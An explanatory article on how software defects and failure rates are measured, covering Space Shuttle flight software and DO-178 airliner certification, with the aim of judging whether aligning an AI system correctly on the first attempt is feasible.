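# Defect rates and costs of high-assurance software, and what they suggest about AI alignment

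## How software defects and failure rates are measured

Software is high-assurance if its makers can offer strong evidence, before anyone depends on it, that it will behave acceptably. Examples include the Space Shuttle's flight code, airliner control programs, some railway signalling systems and seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that allocates a computer's hardware among other programs). A few of these programs have been nearly free of defects, and they have cost far more per line than ordinary code.

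The record of high-assurance software is relevant to AI alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, including in situations its training did not cover. Some researchers think people would get only one attempt at aligning a powerful enough system, since a serious mistake might leave nobody able to correct it. If near-perfect software is possible but expensive, does that suggest that aligning such a system on the first attempt is feasible or hopeless?

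Engineers measure the quality of software by counting its defects or by counting how often it fails in use. These two measures can lead to very different judgments of the same software.

### Faults, failures and specifications

For example, a 200-line program might run the pump that fills a water tank in a cellar. It reads a level sensor once a second, averages the valid readings from the last ten seconds, and switches the pump off when the average reaches three metres. The programmer forgot that the sensor might give no valid readings for ten seconds. If that happens, the program divides by zero when it calculates the average and halts, leaving the pump running.

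A fault, also called a defect or bug, is a mistake in the software, whether or not it ever causes trouble. A failure is an occasion on which the running system does something it should not. Suppose a programmer forgets to handle the case where a cellar's water sensor stops sending a signal. The fault exists as soon as the code is written, but the failure may not occur until years later, when a loose cable disconnects the sensor and the cellar floods.

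Defect density is the number of known faults per thousand lines of code. With one known fault in 200 lines, the pump program has a density of five. Failure rate is the number of failures per unit of use, such as an hour, a mile or a run, and for the pump program it depends on the cable. In a house where the sensor drops out for ten seconds once in twenty years, the program fails once in twenty years. In a house with a corroded connector, the same program may fail every week, although its defect density is unchanged. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) wrote that a reliability figure for any software applies to a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to use a figure measured in one environment to predict reliability in another.

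To call the flood a failure is to assume some statement of what should have happened. A specification is a precise statement of what the software must do, for example that the pump shall be off whenever the water stands at three metres or higher. Verification means checking that the software meets its specification, and a reviewer who spots the division by zero is doing that. Validation means checking that the specification asks for what people need. Suppose the tank has a crack at 2.8 metres. A program that meets its specification perfectly will still flood the cellar, and no amount of verification will find the reason. Formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification, would catch the division by zero and miss the crack. Littlewood and Strigini saw this as the deeper of two problems with proofs, the shallower being that proofs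 can contain errors: a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, and the description may not match the world. (The "validation" in their title has a wider sense, that of gaining confidence that a system has reached its reliability goal. The usual word for such confidence, when evidence backs it, is assurance.)

The operating envelope is the range of conditions for which engineers designed and checked a system. For the pump, that might mean liquid water and a steady power supply. In a hard frost, ice could hold the sensor's float at two metres while the pump keeps running, so the program's good record in summer could not be used to predict its reliability in frost. *Software for Dependable Systems* (National Research Council, 2007) starts from the premise that no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so a useful claim has to specify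 which ones it covers. Some systems also have a safe state, a condition they can fall back to without harm. The pump's safe state is off. If the builder had wired it to stop whenever the program stopped, the same fault would have left the tank low.

### Defect densities of ordinary code

*Defects Density*, a set of lecture slides by yegor256, quotes a range of 1 to 25 errors per thousand lines for delivered software, taken from Steve McConnell's programming handbook *Code Complete* (2004). The slides also quote figures for Microsoft of 10 to 20 errors per thousand lines during testing and 0.5 in the released product. At 1 to 25 errors per thousand lines, a commercial product of a million lines ships with 1,000 to 25,000 errors.

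Other counts fall well outside that range. A columnist at eWeek, a trade magazine, described a 2003 worldwide survey of 104 projects in which users and developers reported 15 defects per 100,000 lines during the first twelve months of service. That is 0.15 per thousand, about a seventh of McConnell's lower bound. Some of the gap arises because the survey covered only one year of reports and so missed faults that nobody had encountered yet. The column was a correction, because the first version of the survey had given a figure one-fifth as high. The researchers had entered a zero for every project that left the question blank.

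Even careful defect counts are hard to compare. *Software metrics* (Fenton and Neil, 1999) notes that a line of assembly language, which is close to the machine's own instructions, is not comparable in effort or function to a line of a high-level language, so rewriting a program in another language can change its defect density without changing what it does. Counts also differ in which defects they include. Fenton and Neil found that companies were still combining defects discovered during development with those discovered in operation, which makes code look worse when it has been tested more thoroughly.

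The largest difficulty with defect density is that it counts only known faults, and people know about the faults they have looked for. Researchers found that three climate models had far fewer reported defects per thousand lines than software from other fields, and took this as a sign of high quality. Derek Jones, on a blog page headed *Programming using genetic algorithms*, concluded instead that the climate code was probably less reliable.

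A case study described by Fenton and Neil provides some hard evidence for that suspicion. It covers two releases of a large commercial system, divided into many hundreds of modules, for which Fenton and a colleague had fault counts from several phases of testing and from later operation. Nearly all the faults found before release were in modules that later showed almost no faults in use. This suggests that a high count before release more likely reflects thorough testing than poor code. That explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, since there were no records of how much testing each module had received. Fenton and Neil did not present the pattern as a general law.

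### Adams's data on rare faults

Even a complete count of faults would be a poor guide to how often a program fails, because faults differ enormously in how often they cause failures. The classic evidence is E. N. Adams's 1984 analysis of service records for IBM software products. Littlewood and Strigini report that about one third of the faults in that analysis each caused errors only about once in every 5,000 years of execution. Fenton and Neil report from the same analysis that a small proportion of the faults caused most of the failures that customers saw.

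A program with many faults can fail far less often than a program with one. If a program has a thousand faults, each causing a failure once in 5,000 years of execution on average, it fails about once in five years. A program with a single fault that causes a failure every week fails 260 times as often. Rare faults still matter in widely used programs, because ten thousand copies running day and night accumulate 5,000 years of execution in six months.

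Adams asked whether customers should install fixes for faults that had not yet troubled them. He found that most of the benefit came from removing a few high-rate faults that turned up early in a product's life. After that, a typical customer did better to wait until a fault caused trouble before installing its fix, because a fix can introduce a new mistake. Littlewood and Strigini cite the same paper for the observation that in some large systems with long histories of repair, reliability levels off, and eventually the next fix is as likely to make the software worse as better.

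The same unevenness explains why debugging slows down. Programmers find and remove the faults with high rates first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing each one improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini analyzed test data from a command and control system. By the 40th failure, the total time on test was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure. By the 130th, it was about 70 times. Between those two failures, the total time on test grew nearly twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

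### How long a failure-free test must run

If counting faults does not reveal a program's failure rate, the alternative is to run the program and measure it. Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, worked out what this would require for life-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Software does not wear out, so they attributed the randomness of its failures to the inputs it receives from the outside world.

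If a program fails on any one input with a small probability q and receives K inputs an hour, the probability that it runs for t hours without failing is (1 − q)^(Kt), which is very nearly e^(−qKt). The failure rate per hour is qK.

From here a short step leads to what statisticians call the rule of three. A tester runs the program for t hours and sees no failure. If the true rate were p or worse, the chance of so clean a run would be at most e^(−pt). For 95% confidence the tester wants that chance to be no more than 5%, so that a program this bad would slip through at most one time in twenty. Setting e^(−pt) equal to 0.05 gives pt = ln 20, which is 2.996, and therefore

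t ≈ 3/p.

Showing with 95% confidence that a program fails less than once in a thousand hours requires running it for 3,000 hours, or about four months, without a failure. For a rate below once in a billion hours, it requires 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years.

The target of fewer than one failure per billion hours comes from civil aviation. Regulators set it for catastrophic failures in the systems of transport aircraft, though they left software faults out of the calculation. Littlewood and Strigini cite an estimate that even a system that just meets the target has about a one in ten chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over thirty years, and an aircraft has many such systems.

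The derivation assumes that the failure rate is constant, that test inputs resemble those of real use, that the tester notices every failure, and that no failures occur during the test. If one failure occurs and the programmers leave the code alone, the required amount of testing rises to about 4.7/p. If they repair the code, a cautious assessor restarts the test from zero, because the repair may have introduced a worse defect.

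Butler and Finelli set a stricter target, one chance in a billion of failure over a ten-hour mission, and calculated how long it would take on average to see a single failure. It would take 1.14 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with ten thousand, but they doubted that anyone could afford to test more than ten copies of such expensive systems.

They then considered ways around the problem, including faster testing, which helps when a system receives inputs rarely. If a system receives one input a day in service and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing fall to 1.3 years. A flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so faster testing saves no time at that speed.

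Another approach is to extrapolate with a reliability growth model, which fits a curve to a program's improvement as programmers remove faults. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input had fallen from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend held, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

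The remaining option is redundancy, in which three teams write the same program separately and a voting mechanism takes the majority answer. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two will fail together about three times in a trillion. This calculation depends on independence, which John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even when the teams never speak to each other, because some inputs are harder than others and tend to make every team's version fail. A particular set of versions might still be close to independent, but checking takes too long. In an example from Butler and Finelli, a system could run for a century without a joint failure and still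 be several hundred times less reliable than the independence calculation implied.

*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) revisits the pair's 1993 argument in light of much faster computers. Engineers can now run very long tests on simulated hardware, but an error in the test equipment, or in whatever decides whether each answer was right, can hide a failure however long the test runs. Littlewood and Strigini thought their basic message still held. They also corrected readers who believed they had set a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system, and a protection system with a few lines of code and no operating system is a different case from air traffic control. Meanwhile, the planners of a new British nuclear reactor wanted a protection system that would fail at most once in a billion demands,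 a hundred times stricter than the requirement for the Sizewell B plant twenty years before.

### Shortening the test with prior evidence

The rule of three uses only the test results. Assessors also know who wrote the program and how, what the reviewers found, and perhaps that someone has proved parts of it correct. Bayesian statistics, which treats probability as a degree of belief and revises it as evidence arrives, can combine this knowledge with the test results. The natural reply to Butler and Finelli is that doing so should shorten the test.

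Littlewood and Strigini examined this reply in 1993 and found that it helped only a little. For an observer with no prior opinion, t hours without failure give even odds of surviving another t hours, so even odds of surviving a billion hours require a billion hours of failure-free testing. A good record on earlier projects adds limited confidence. If a team's method has succeeded in all n of its projects, and the assessor began with no view of it, the probability that the next project succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, there is still a one in twelve chance that the next project fails. They also showed that an observer who expects a million hours without failure after testing for only a thousand must essentially have believed in the million hours before testing began.

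An expert can seldom supply the complete probability curve that Bayesian inference needs as a starting belief. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) examines claims that rest on an expert's partial beliefs. The approach that has developed around such claims is called conservative Bayesian inference. The expert states only the beliefs they can defend, and the assessor fills in the rest of the curve in the way least favourable to the program.

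A simple case shows how much this buys. Suppose the expert believes, with probability θ, that the program contains no fault that could ever cause a failure, and declines to say anything about the alternative. The least favourable assumption is that an imperfect program fails at a rate just above p, bad enough to miss the target and otherwise as hard as possible to catch. After t hours without failure, the confidence that the rate is no worse than p is then

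θ / (θ + (1 − θ)e^(−pt)).

With a target of one failure per billion hours and a required confidence of 95%, the test times come out as follows.

| Prior belief that the program is perfect | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 336,000 years |
| 90% | 85,000 years |
| 94% | 22,000 years |
| 95% | none |

An expert who thinks there is a 50% chance that the software is perfect barely shortens the test. One who is 90% sure cuts it to a quarter of its length, which is still far too long to be practical. The test becomes short only when the expert is already almost as confident as the test was supposed to make them. For modest targets, the same saving is useful. Littlewood and Strigini reported in 1993 that British guidelines for nuclear plants did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Demonstrating that rate takes about 30,000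 demands without failure without any prior belief that the software is perfect, and about 7,500 with a 90% belief. Both are feasible on a test rig.

The weak point is the source of the 90%. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini argued that good practice and proof are best read as evidence about the probability that a program is perfect. They complained that nobody was collecting the data needed to estimate this probability, such as how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

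### How trained neural networks differ

Everything so far assumes a program that people wrote. Someone wrote each line of the pump program for a reason, and anyone who finds the fault can point to the line and fix it. In a neural network, people write the code that defines a structure of simple arithmetic operations and the code that trains it. The network's behaviour comes from the numbers inside that structure, billions of them in a large language model, which training adjusts little by little until the outputs fit the examples or earn a high score. Nobody chose any of those numbers for a reason that a reviewer could check, and there is often no specification beyond the examples and the scoring. Faults per thousand lines therefore has no obvious counterpart, and whether defects in a language model can be counted at all is a separate question. Failure rate is easier to apply, because people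 can judge a network's outputs right or wrong. The rule of three therefore applies under the same conditions as before, including that the test inputs resemble those the network will receive in use.

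## Space Shuttle flight software

Engineers wrote the Space Shuttle's flight software line by line against a detailed specification and recorded the faults they found. The records run from before the first flight in 1981 to the last in 2011, so they show how the number of faults changed over time.

The software on the Space Shuttle, NASA's reusable spacecraft, took control about half a minute before launch. It started the main engines, lit the solid rocket boosters, steered the spacecraft and throttled its engines during the climb, released the boosters, and shut the engines down in orbit. It also controlled manoeuvres in orbit and the return to Earth. The National Academies' *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996) puts the software at about 420,000 lines of code.

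During critical phases, four computers ran identical copies of the flight software. Every 3 to 4 milliseconds they compared their inputs and outputs, and the operating system dropped any computer that had failed. *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World* (Garman, 1981) explains that NASA used four because it wanted the Shuttle to keep working fully after one failure and to return safely after a second. A vote takes three computers, so the Shuttle had to start with four to still have enough for a vote after losing one.

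Running identical copies of the program on four computers protects against broken hardware, but a fault in the program could stop all four at once. Chevers reports in *The Backup Flight System* that a review panel considered a first flight without a backup an unnecessary risk, partly because the pilots had no direct manual control. IBM was already writing the primary program, so NASA had Rockwell International write another for a fifth computer. Astronauts could switch control to the backup but not back again. Both companies worked from the same requirements and used the same compiler, so a mistake in the requirements could end up in both programs. Even separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

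### How the group wrote and checked code

*They Write the Right Stuff* (Fishman 2007) describes the group responsible for the primary software as it was in 1996, when it had 260 people and belonged to Lockheed Martin.

An engineer would propose a change to the software, and if NASA approved the idea, NASA and the contractor agreed on new requirements. United Space Alliance (2001), a later contractor, put this phase at about nine months. A change to let the Shuttle navigate by GPS affected 6,366 lines, or 1.5% of the program. Its specification ran to 2,500 pages, about one page for every two or three lines of code. The specification for the whole program filled 40,000 pages.

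Programmers could not change a line of code without a specification for the change. A database held the history of every line, including when and why someone had changed it and which document called for the change.

The programmers inspected new code in moderated meetings before passing it to the verifiers, a separate group with its own managers. The verifiers then ran the code through simulated flights and tried to make it fail. The programmers wanted to leave them nothing to find, and the verifiers complained that the programmers were reducing their testing time. Fishman reports that the shuttle software group found 85% of its errors before formal testing began and 99.9% before it delivered the program to NASA. After the Challenger accident of 1986, NASA added another independent verification effort, and the National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development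 Processes* (1993) argued for keeping it.

Another database listed every error the group had found in almost twenty years. Each entry recorded how the error got into the program and why each check had missed it. The group used this history to predict how many errors a new version should contain. If programmers and testers found fewer than predicted, they kept looking.

They also asked what in their process had let each error through, and where else the same mistake might be. In one case, the Shuttle's robot arm stopped moving while astronauts were training with it, because a rounding error made its wrist appear to have turned past a full circle. The fault was not critical, but the group searched the rest of the program for similar calculations and found eight. Seven were harmless, but the eighth was used to point the main antenna, and a failure there could have cut off communication with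 the ground at a critical time.

### Cost and errors per release

The group's budget was $35 million a year, or about $83 per line of code and $135,000 per member of staff. The budget paid for maintaining and modifying an existing program. The original development was a separate expense, and NASA's *Computers in Spaceflight* describes the Shuttle's software as far beyond any earlier NASA system in effort and cost.

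Fishman reports that the last three versions had one error each, and the last eleven had 17 in total. One error in 420,000 lines is 0.0024 defects per thousand lines, about 400 times lower than the bottom of McConnell's range for delivered software.

This figure makes the process look better than it was, because most of each version was old code that had already flown. Over nine releases, the changes averaged about 45,000 lines per release, or a tenth of the program. If the one error in a version came from those changes, the rate was about 0.02 per thousand changed lines. That is still about 45 times better than McConnell's lower bound.

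The same numbers give a rough estimate of how many errors the programmers originally made. If one error survived and the group had caught 99.9%, there were about a thousand errors to begin with, or around 20 per thousand changed lines. Microsoft's figure for code during testing was 10 to 20. The inputs are rounded, but Shuttle programmers seem to have made mistakes about as often as other programmers and caught far more of them.

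### Faults that flew undetected

The 1996 counts describe a program that had been flying for fifteen years. *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (Orr, 2015) covers the earlier period. James Orr tested the software before the first flight, when computer time was so scarce that he got three hours each weekend. One of his tests needed 18 hours of computer time, so it took six or seven weeks to finish.

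Before the first flight, the team recorded 2,764 errors in the 16 major releases it had issued to laboratories and training simulators. Nobody recorded at the time how serious each error was. In later data, about 1 in 50 of the errors affecting ascent and re-entry could have destroyed the vehicle. From that rate, Orr estimated that the team had removed about 55 such errors before anyone flew.

Orr lists six other faults that remained in the software during flights and could have killed a crew. Four of them were present on the first flight. One of those four was discovered in September 1981, when the crew of the second flight was in a simulator, rehearsing an emergency landing in Spain after the loss of all three engines. All four computers froze. The last engine had failed about a second after the one before it, which interrupted a routine that connects propellant tanks to the steering jets.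 The routine restarted without resetting a variable, and the program jumped to an arbitrary place in its code. The crew switched to the backup, which worked.

The team then audited all the code that needed several passes to finish a task, since other routines might fail in the same way if interrupted. Fishman later praised this search for similar errors, but it missed one in the same routine. Reviewers had apparently looked at the variable involved and decided it was not a problem, because the requirements were confusing. Shuttles flew with the fault until 1986. If it had been triggered, switching to the backup would not have saved the crew, because the jets would already have lost their fuel supply.

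When Challenger broke up in January 1986, the flight software still contained more than 300 faults that people would find over the next 25 years. If the software was already close to its later size, that is about 0.7 faults per thousand lines of code, slightly worse than the 0.5 quoted for Microsoft's released products. NASA grounded the fleet until September 1988. During that time, the team carried out audits and extra testing and found the remaining five of the six dangerous faults. After flights resumed, nobody found another potentially fatal fault in software that had flown.

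The physicist Richard Feynman examined the software in 1986 as a member of the presidential commission on the Challenger accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he harshly criticized managers who put the chance of losing a Shuttle at 1 in 100,000 when working engineers put it at about 1 in 100, but he rated the software checking system and the attitude behind it "of the highest quality". The software team took any error found in verification very seriously and studied its origin. Such errors had been found only about six times. Feynman saw none of the gradual lowering of standards that he had found in the work on the boosters and main engines. He was judging the team's habits, so his praise is compatible with the 300 faults still in the program.

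In its 1993 assessment, the National Research Council counted 16 errors of the highest severity in versions of the software released since 1981. Eight were in code used on flights, but none was triggered in flight. Twelve less serious errors did occur in flight. Three threatened the mission, and crews and controllers worked around the other nine.

The dangerous faults never caused a failure in flight because each needed rare circumstances. One required an engine to fail within 40 milliseconds of booster ignition, and Orr put the chance of that at roughly 1 in 100,000. NASA's risk analysts estimated the chance of a catastrophic software failure during ascent at 1 in 600 for the first flight and 1 in 4,400 near the end of the programme. The flight record is too short to confirm such numbers. The astronaut Mike Mullane noted in Amazing Stories (2015) that no crew engaged the backup in 135 missions.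 By the rule of three, 135 flights without a failure support only a claim of less than one failure in 45 flights, assuming the software stayed the same throughout.

The software therefore reached its near-zero error counts over time. Fishman reports that the group had cut its error rate by 90% in the ten years before his visit, though it was already considered world-class at the start of that decade. The first flight succeeded after 16 releases and thousands of corrections, but its software still contained four potentially fatal faults, which nothing triggered during the flight.

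### The 1981 launch delay

The first flight also started two days late because of a software fault. On 10 April 1981, about 20 minutes before the planned launch, the crew tried to start the backup program, but it would not synchronise with the primary program, which had been running without visible trouble for almost 30 hours. Garman, deputy chief of NASA's spacecraft software division, traced the failure to two small changes that programmers had made one and two years earlier.

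The fault was in how the computers told the time. If each computer read the clock separately, one might get 2:59.999 and another 3:00.001, and they would act on different cycles. Instead, they took the time from the next task on a schedule that was identical in every computer. With hundreds of tasks each second, that time was always close to the present. The first computer to start up had no scheduled tasks yet, so it was supposed to read the clock directly. It then calculated a start time, slightly in the future, that would keep its regular cycle of work in step with the data the spacecraft sent to the ground.

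About two years before the flight, programmers changed the start-up sequence to use a common subroutine for setting up data connections. The subroutine contained a short delay, which put an entry on the list, and the first computer used that entry as the current time. This was harmless at first because the entry was only slightly in the future. About a year later, programmers lengthened the delay a little to fix an overload elsewhere. From then on, each start-up had a 1 in 67 chance of going wrong. In that case, the computer would use a "current time" so far ahead that the start time it had calculated appeared to have passed already. The operating system would then wait for the next cycle, and nearly all the processing would run one cycle late.

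A few tasks did not depend on the calculated start time, so they ran on schedule, one cycle ahead of everything else. Rockwell had designed the backup to ignore any connection with unexpected traffic, so that a failing primary could not corrupt it. The backup therefore ignored two of the four main groups of connections and could not get ready to take over.

Restarting the computers cleared the problem. The timing could go wrong only at start-up, so once NASA had checked it, the fault could not appear during the flight. The Shuttle launched on 12 April, and an IBM analyst worked out the full cause that afternoon.

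Testers would have needed about 200 start-ups for a 95% chance of seeing the fault, by the rule of three. Most simulations skipped a full start-up because it was expensive. Those that included one could reveal the fault only if they ran both programs together or modelled the outgoing data accurately. One laboratory apparently hit the fault four months before the flight, but a failure that does not recur is easy to blame on the equipment.

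Garman did not think better rules would have prevented the fault. Textbook methods depended on knowing the requirements before writing code, which in his experience almost never happened. He asked researchers for ways to modify software reliably. He reported that his colleagues still argued about whether the backup, with its added complexity, had made the Shuttle more reliable overall.

### The rendezvous failure on STS-49

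In May 1992, on mission STS-49, the crew of the Shuttle Endeavour set out to repair a communications satellite stranded in the wrong orbit. They tried to capture it on two days and failed. During their third approach, the onboard software failed to compute the next engine burn. The routine repeats a calculation until the answer settles, and this time it never did. The routine had worked 35 times earlier in the mission. The crew reloaded the software, and it failed again.

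Three astronauts were waiting in the airlock for a spacewalk. The Shuttle did not have enough propellant to delay this approach and still make another later. Mission Control chose to delay, which gave the crew one more orbit, about 90 minutes, to collect radar data. Controllers then calculated the burns on the ground and read them to the crew by radio. The astronauts caught the satellite by hand.

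Goodman (2007), in *Lessons Learned From Seven Space Shuttle Missions*, traces the failure to the correction of a library function that picks the middle of three numbers. In 1989, engineers discovered that the function, which was meant for numbers stored with many digits, handled them as if they had fewer. They analysed every use of the function and corrected it. However, the burn routine supplied one number stored with many digits and two stored with fewer, and with the corrected function this mixture could occasionally stop the calculation from settling on an answer. STS-49 was the first mission to attempt a rendezvous after the correction. Neither extensive tests on real flight computers nor simulations with the crew had revealed the problem.

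Programmers then repaired the burn routine and added code to help it settle. In September 1993, four days before the planned launch of mission STS-51, the added code caused a new failure in a simulation. Engineers found the cause by the evening before launch and briefed the crew on a workaround, which the crew did not need. Goodman concluded that nobody should change flight-critical software without an identifiable benefit. Adams had given IBM's customers similar advice about installing fixes.

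### What the low error rate depended on

Fishman lists some of the group's advantages. It had one product, a program for one kind of spacecraft, and one well-informed customer. Money was not the main constraint by the 1990s, since $35 million was a trivial part of NASA's budget.

The hardware stayed much the same for years at a time. NASA finished moving the fleet to upgraded flight computers in 1991, ten years after the first flight. The upgrade let testers run up to six three-computer tests at once instead of one.

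The software changed slowly, and Feynman wanted it to change even more slowly. He wrote that even a small change in one part of a program could cause errors in another. He argued that NASA could save money by cutting the number of requested changes, and that it should not reduce the quality of testing.

The group also had decades of flights and rehearsals in which to find faults, and skilled people to handle those that appeared. STS-49 succeeded because ground controllers could take over the task the software had failed to do. When the 1981 fault appeared, the Shuttle was still on the launch pad and could safely stay there.

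The software's good record applied to the kinds of flying it had already done. Before mission STS-59 in 1994, a simulation included a turn at 0.003 degrees per second to keep a mapping radar correctly aimed. This was far slower than any turn the Shuttle had made, and a small loss of precision that had not mattered in 13 years of missions made the turn take 62 minutes instead of 31. Programmers corrected the fault before launch.

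The software's quality also depended on what the staff remembered. On STS-69 in 1995, one burn used 4.3 times as much propellant as planned because of a limitation in an algorithm from the 1960s Apollo programme. Early Shuttle engineers had known about the limitation, but nobody had documented it for their successors, and 18 missions had used the algorithm without encountering the problem. Orr (2010), in *Space Shuttle Program Primary Avionics Software System (PASS) Success Legacy*, reports problems with morale and an unstable workforce, which were worst between 1993 and 1998, the period in which Fishman made his admiring visit.

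Repairs were still introducing faults near the end of the programme. In slides for a flight readiness review, NASA (2009) described a recent in-flight anomaly that began with the repair of an earlier fault. Programmers had inserted one item into a block of data that several parts of the software shared. This shifted everything after it, and the computers could no longer reach three commands.

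## Airliner software and the DO-178 standard

Airliner software comes from many suppliers and runs on thousands of aircraft, whereas a single group looked after the Shuttle's primary flight software for a single customer. Regulators therefore judge airliner software against a common standard, DO-178. RTCA, an American non-profit organisation, issued the first version in 1982 and DO-178B in 1992. The current version, DO-178C, dates from December 2011. According to AdaCore's *What is DO-178C?*, DO-178C made modest changes to the core text and added supplements on newer techniques, including formal verification. Most of the published evidence about the standard concerns DO-178B.

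### Hazard analysis and the five levels

Approval starts with engineers listing the aircraft's functions, such as managing fuel, and working out what could happen if each one stopped, went wrong, or operated when it should not. Rushby notes in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011) that losing a function is often less serious than having it misbehave. If a failure would be too dangerous, the engineers change the design, for instance by adding a backup. They then give each piece of software a level based on the worst effect its failure could have.

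| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Target rate for that effect, per flight hour | Objectives in DO-178B | Objectives in DO-178C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | 66 | 71 |
| B | Hazardous, with a large loss of safety margin | 1 in 10 million | 65 | 69 |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 57 | 62 |
| D | Minor | – | 28 | 26 |
| E | None | – | 0 | 0 |

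An objective is something the supplier must show, for example that the code complies with its requirements (the individual statements that make up a specification). At the higher levels, people other than the developers must do more of the checks.

Rushby gives two explanations for the figure of one in a billion. The first is that a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about ten million hours. If each aircraft has 100 possible catastrophic failures and none should ever happen in the fleet, each must occur less than once in a billion hours. The second starts from the record of older aircraft, which had about one serious accident per million hours. System failures caused a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours, and dividing that rate among 100 possible failures also gives one in a billion.

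These targets apply to effects on the aircraft. DO-178 sets no failure rate for the software itself.

Regulators approve only complete aircraft or engines, because many hazards come from interactions between systems. Rushby cites an incident in which false signals about the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after landing, made the slats on the front of the wings retract during take-off.

### Tracing requirements and testing with MC/DC

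Suppliers must link each requirement to the design, code and tests that come from it. Reviewers can then see which requirements have no test, and suppliers must justify or remove any code that has no requirement. A trained neural network has no such line-by-line links, and regulators are developing separate rules for machine learning.

Testers write tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests exercised. At Level C, the tests must execute every statement. At Level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires the tests to show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome on its own.

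For example, in simplified form, the Airbus A320's ground spoilers, wing panels that destroy lift after landing, rise if the pilot has armed them (A) and either both main landing legs are carrying weight (B) or the wheels are spinning fast (C). The decision is A and (B or C). The three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough for MC/DC.

| Test | A: armed | B: weight on both legs | C: wheels spinning | Spoilers rise? |
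|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | yes |
| 2 | false | true | false | no |
| 3 | true | false | false | no |
| 4 | true | false | true | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, so they show that A affects the result. Tests 1 and 3 do the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C. Tests 1 and 2 alone would satisfy Level B, but if a programmer had left out C, they would miss the mistake and test 4 would catch it. For a decision with ten conditions, MC/DC requires at least 11 tests, while testing every combination takes 1,024.

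MC/DC can still miss errors. If the programmer had written "B or C, but not both", all four tests would pass, but the spoilers would stay down in an ordinary landing, when both conditions are true. A tester working from the requirements would probably try an ordinary landing, which is one reason the tests have to be based on the requirements.

Rushby thinks MC/DC has two uses besides thorough testing. Suppliers have to write detailed requirements, because tests written from vague ones will not exercise every condition in the code. MC/DC also exposes dead code, which the tests cannot reach but which might run in unforeseen circumstances.

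### The cost of Level A

Public estimates of what the levels cost vary widely. In *DO-178C Costs Versus Benefits*, Hilderman puts Level D at 15% more than ordinary business software of medium quality, and Level C at 35% more than Level D. He describes the step from B to A as minor, because the extra reliability at Level A comes mainly from duplicated hardware. His consultancy sells help with DO-178. His figures are also hard to reconcile, since the first two steps put Level C about 55% above ordinary business software, but he also writes that DO-178C adds 25% to 40% to initial software costs.

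An older cost study published by Eurocontrol, Europe's air traffic management organisation, gives industry figures of 3 to 12 lines of code per day at Level A, 8 to 20 at Level B, 15 to 40 at Level C and 25 to 64 at Level D. At the midpoints of these ranges, a line at Level A takes about twice as much work as a line at Level B and six times as much as a line at Level D. Some of this difference may come from the kind of software involved, since flight controls are harder to write than cabin systems at any level.

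Synopsys, which sold a tool for checking code, put the typical cost of certification at $25 to $100 per line, and up to double that for the most critical code. None of these sources published project accounts that an outsider could check. Level A probably costs more than Level B, somewhere between slightly more and twice as much.

### Static analysis of the C-130J

If Level A produces better code than Level B, independent inspection should find fewer faults in Level A code. The British Ministry of Defence commissioned such an inspection of software for the Lockheed C-130J, a military transport aircraft. The inspectors used static analysis, which examines code without running it.

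Andy German, of the defence research company QinetiQ, described results from military aircraft software in CrossTalk (2003). Analysts found 4 anomalies per thousand lines in code written in SPARK, a restricted language designed for proof. They found 25 in average Ada code and 500 in the worst C program. About 1% of the anomalies had safety implications. German reported no significant difference between Levels A and B, and surprising amounts of dead code at both. Analysing an aircraft's roughly 500,000 lines of safety-critical code cost less than $13 million on average, or less than $26 per line.

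People have often cited these results as evidence of faults in certified software. Dewi Daniels, who led one of the analysis teams, disputed that reading in *Thorough Test Suite?* (2019). Most of the code had not been through DO-178B verification when his colleagues analysed it. They also counted everything from potentially catastrophic faults to spelling mistakes in documents. Daniels himself analysed the worst program, which the approval engineer rejected. Its supplier had never written safety-critical software before.

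Daniels also acknowledged in *Thorough Test Suite?* that some of the software may have been fully verified, and other accounts of the project describe serious errors in code already certified to Level A. The analysis therefore cannot provide a defect density for certified software. It is better evidence about programming languages and suppliers, although the SPARK result comes from a single program. Daniels added in *Autonomous Vehicles and "Hacking" Threats* (2014) that the best C program had fewer defects than the average Ada program.

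### The safety record and faulty requirements

Daniels (2014) wrote in *The Efficacy of DO-178B* that more than 22,000 certified jets were in service and that nobody had attributed the loss of one in passenger service to a software failure. He called this comforting and surprising. Since then, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft have crashed after a flight-control function repeatedly pushed their noses down.

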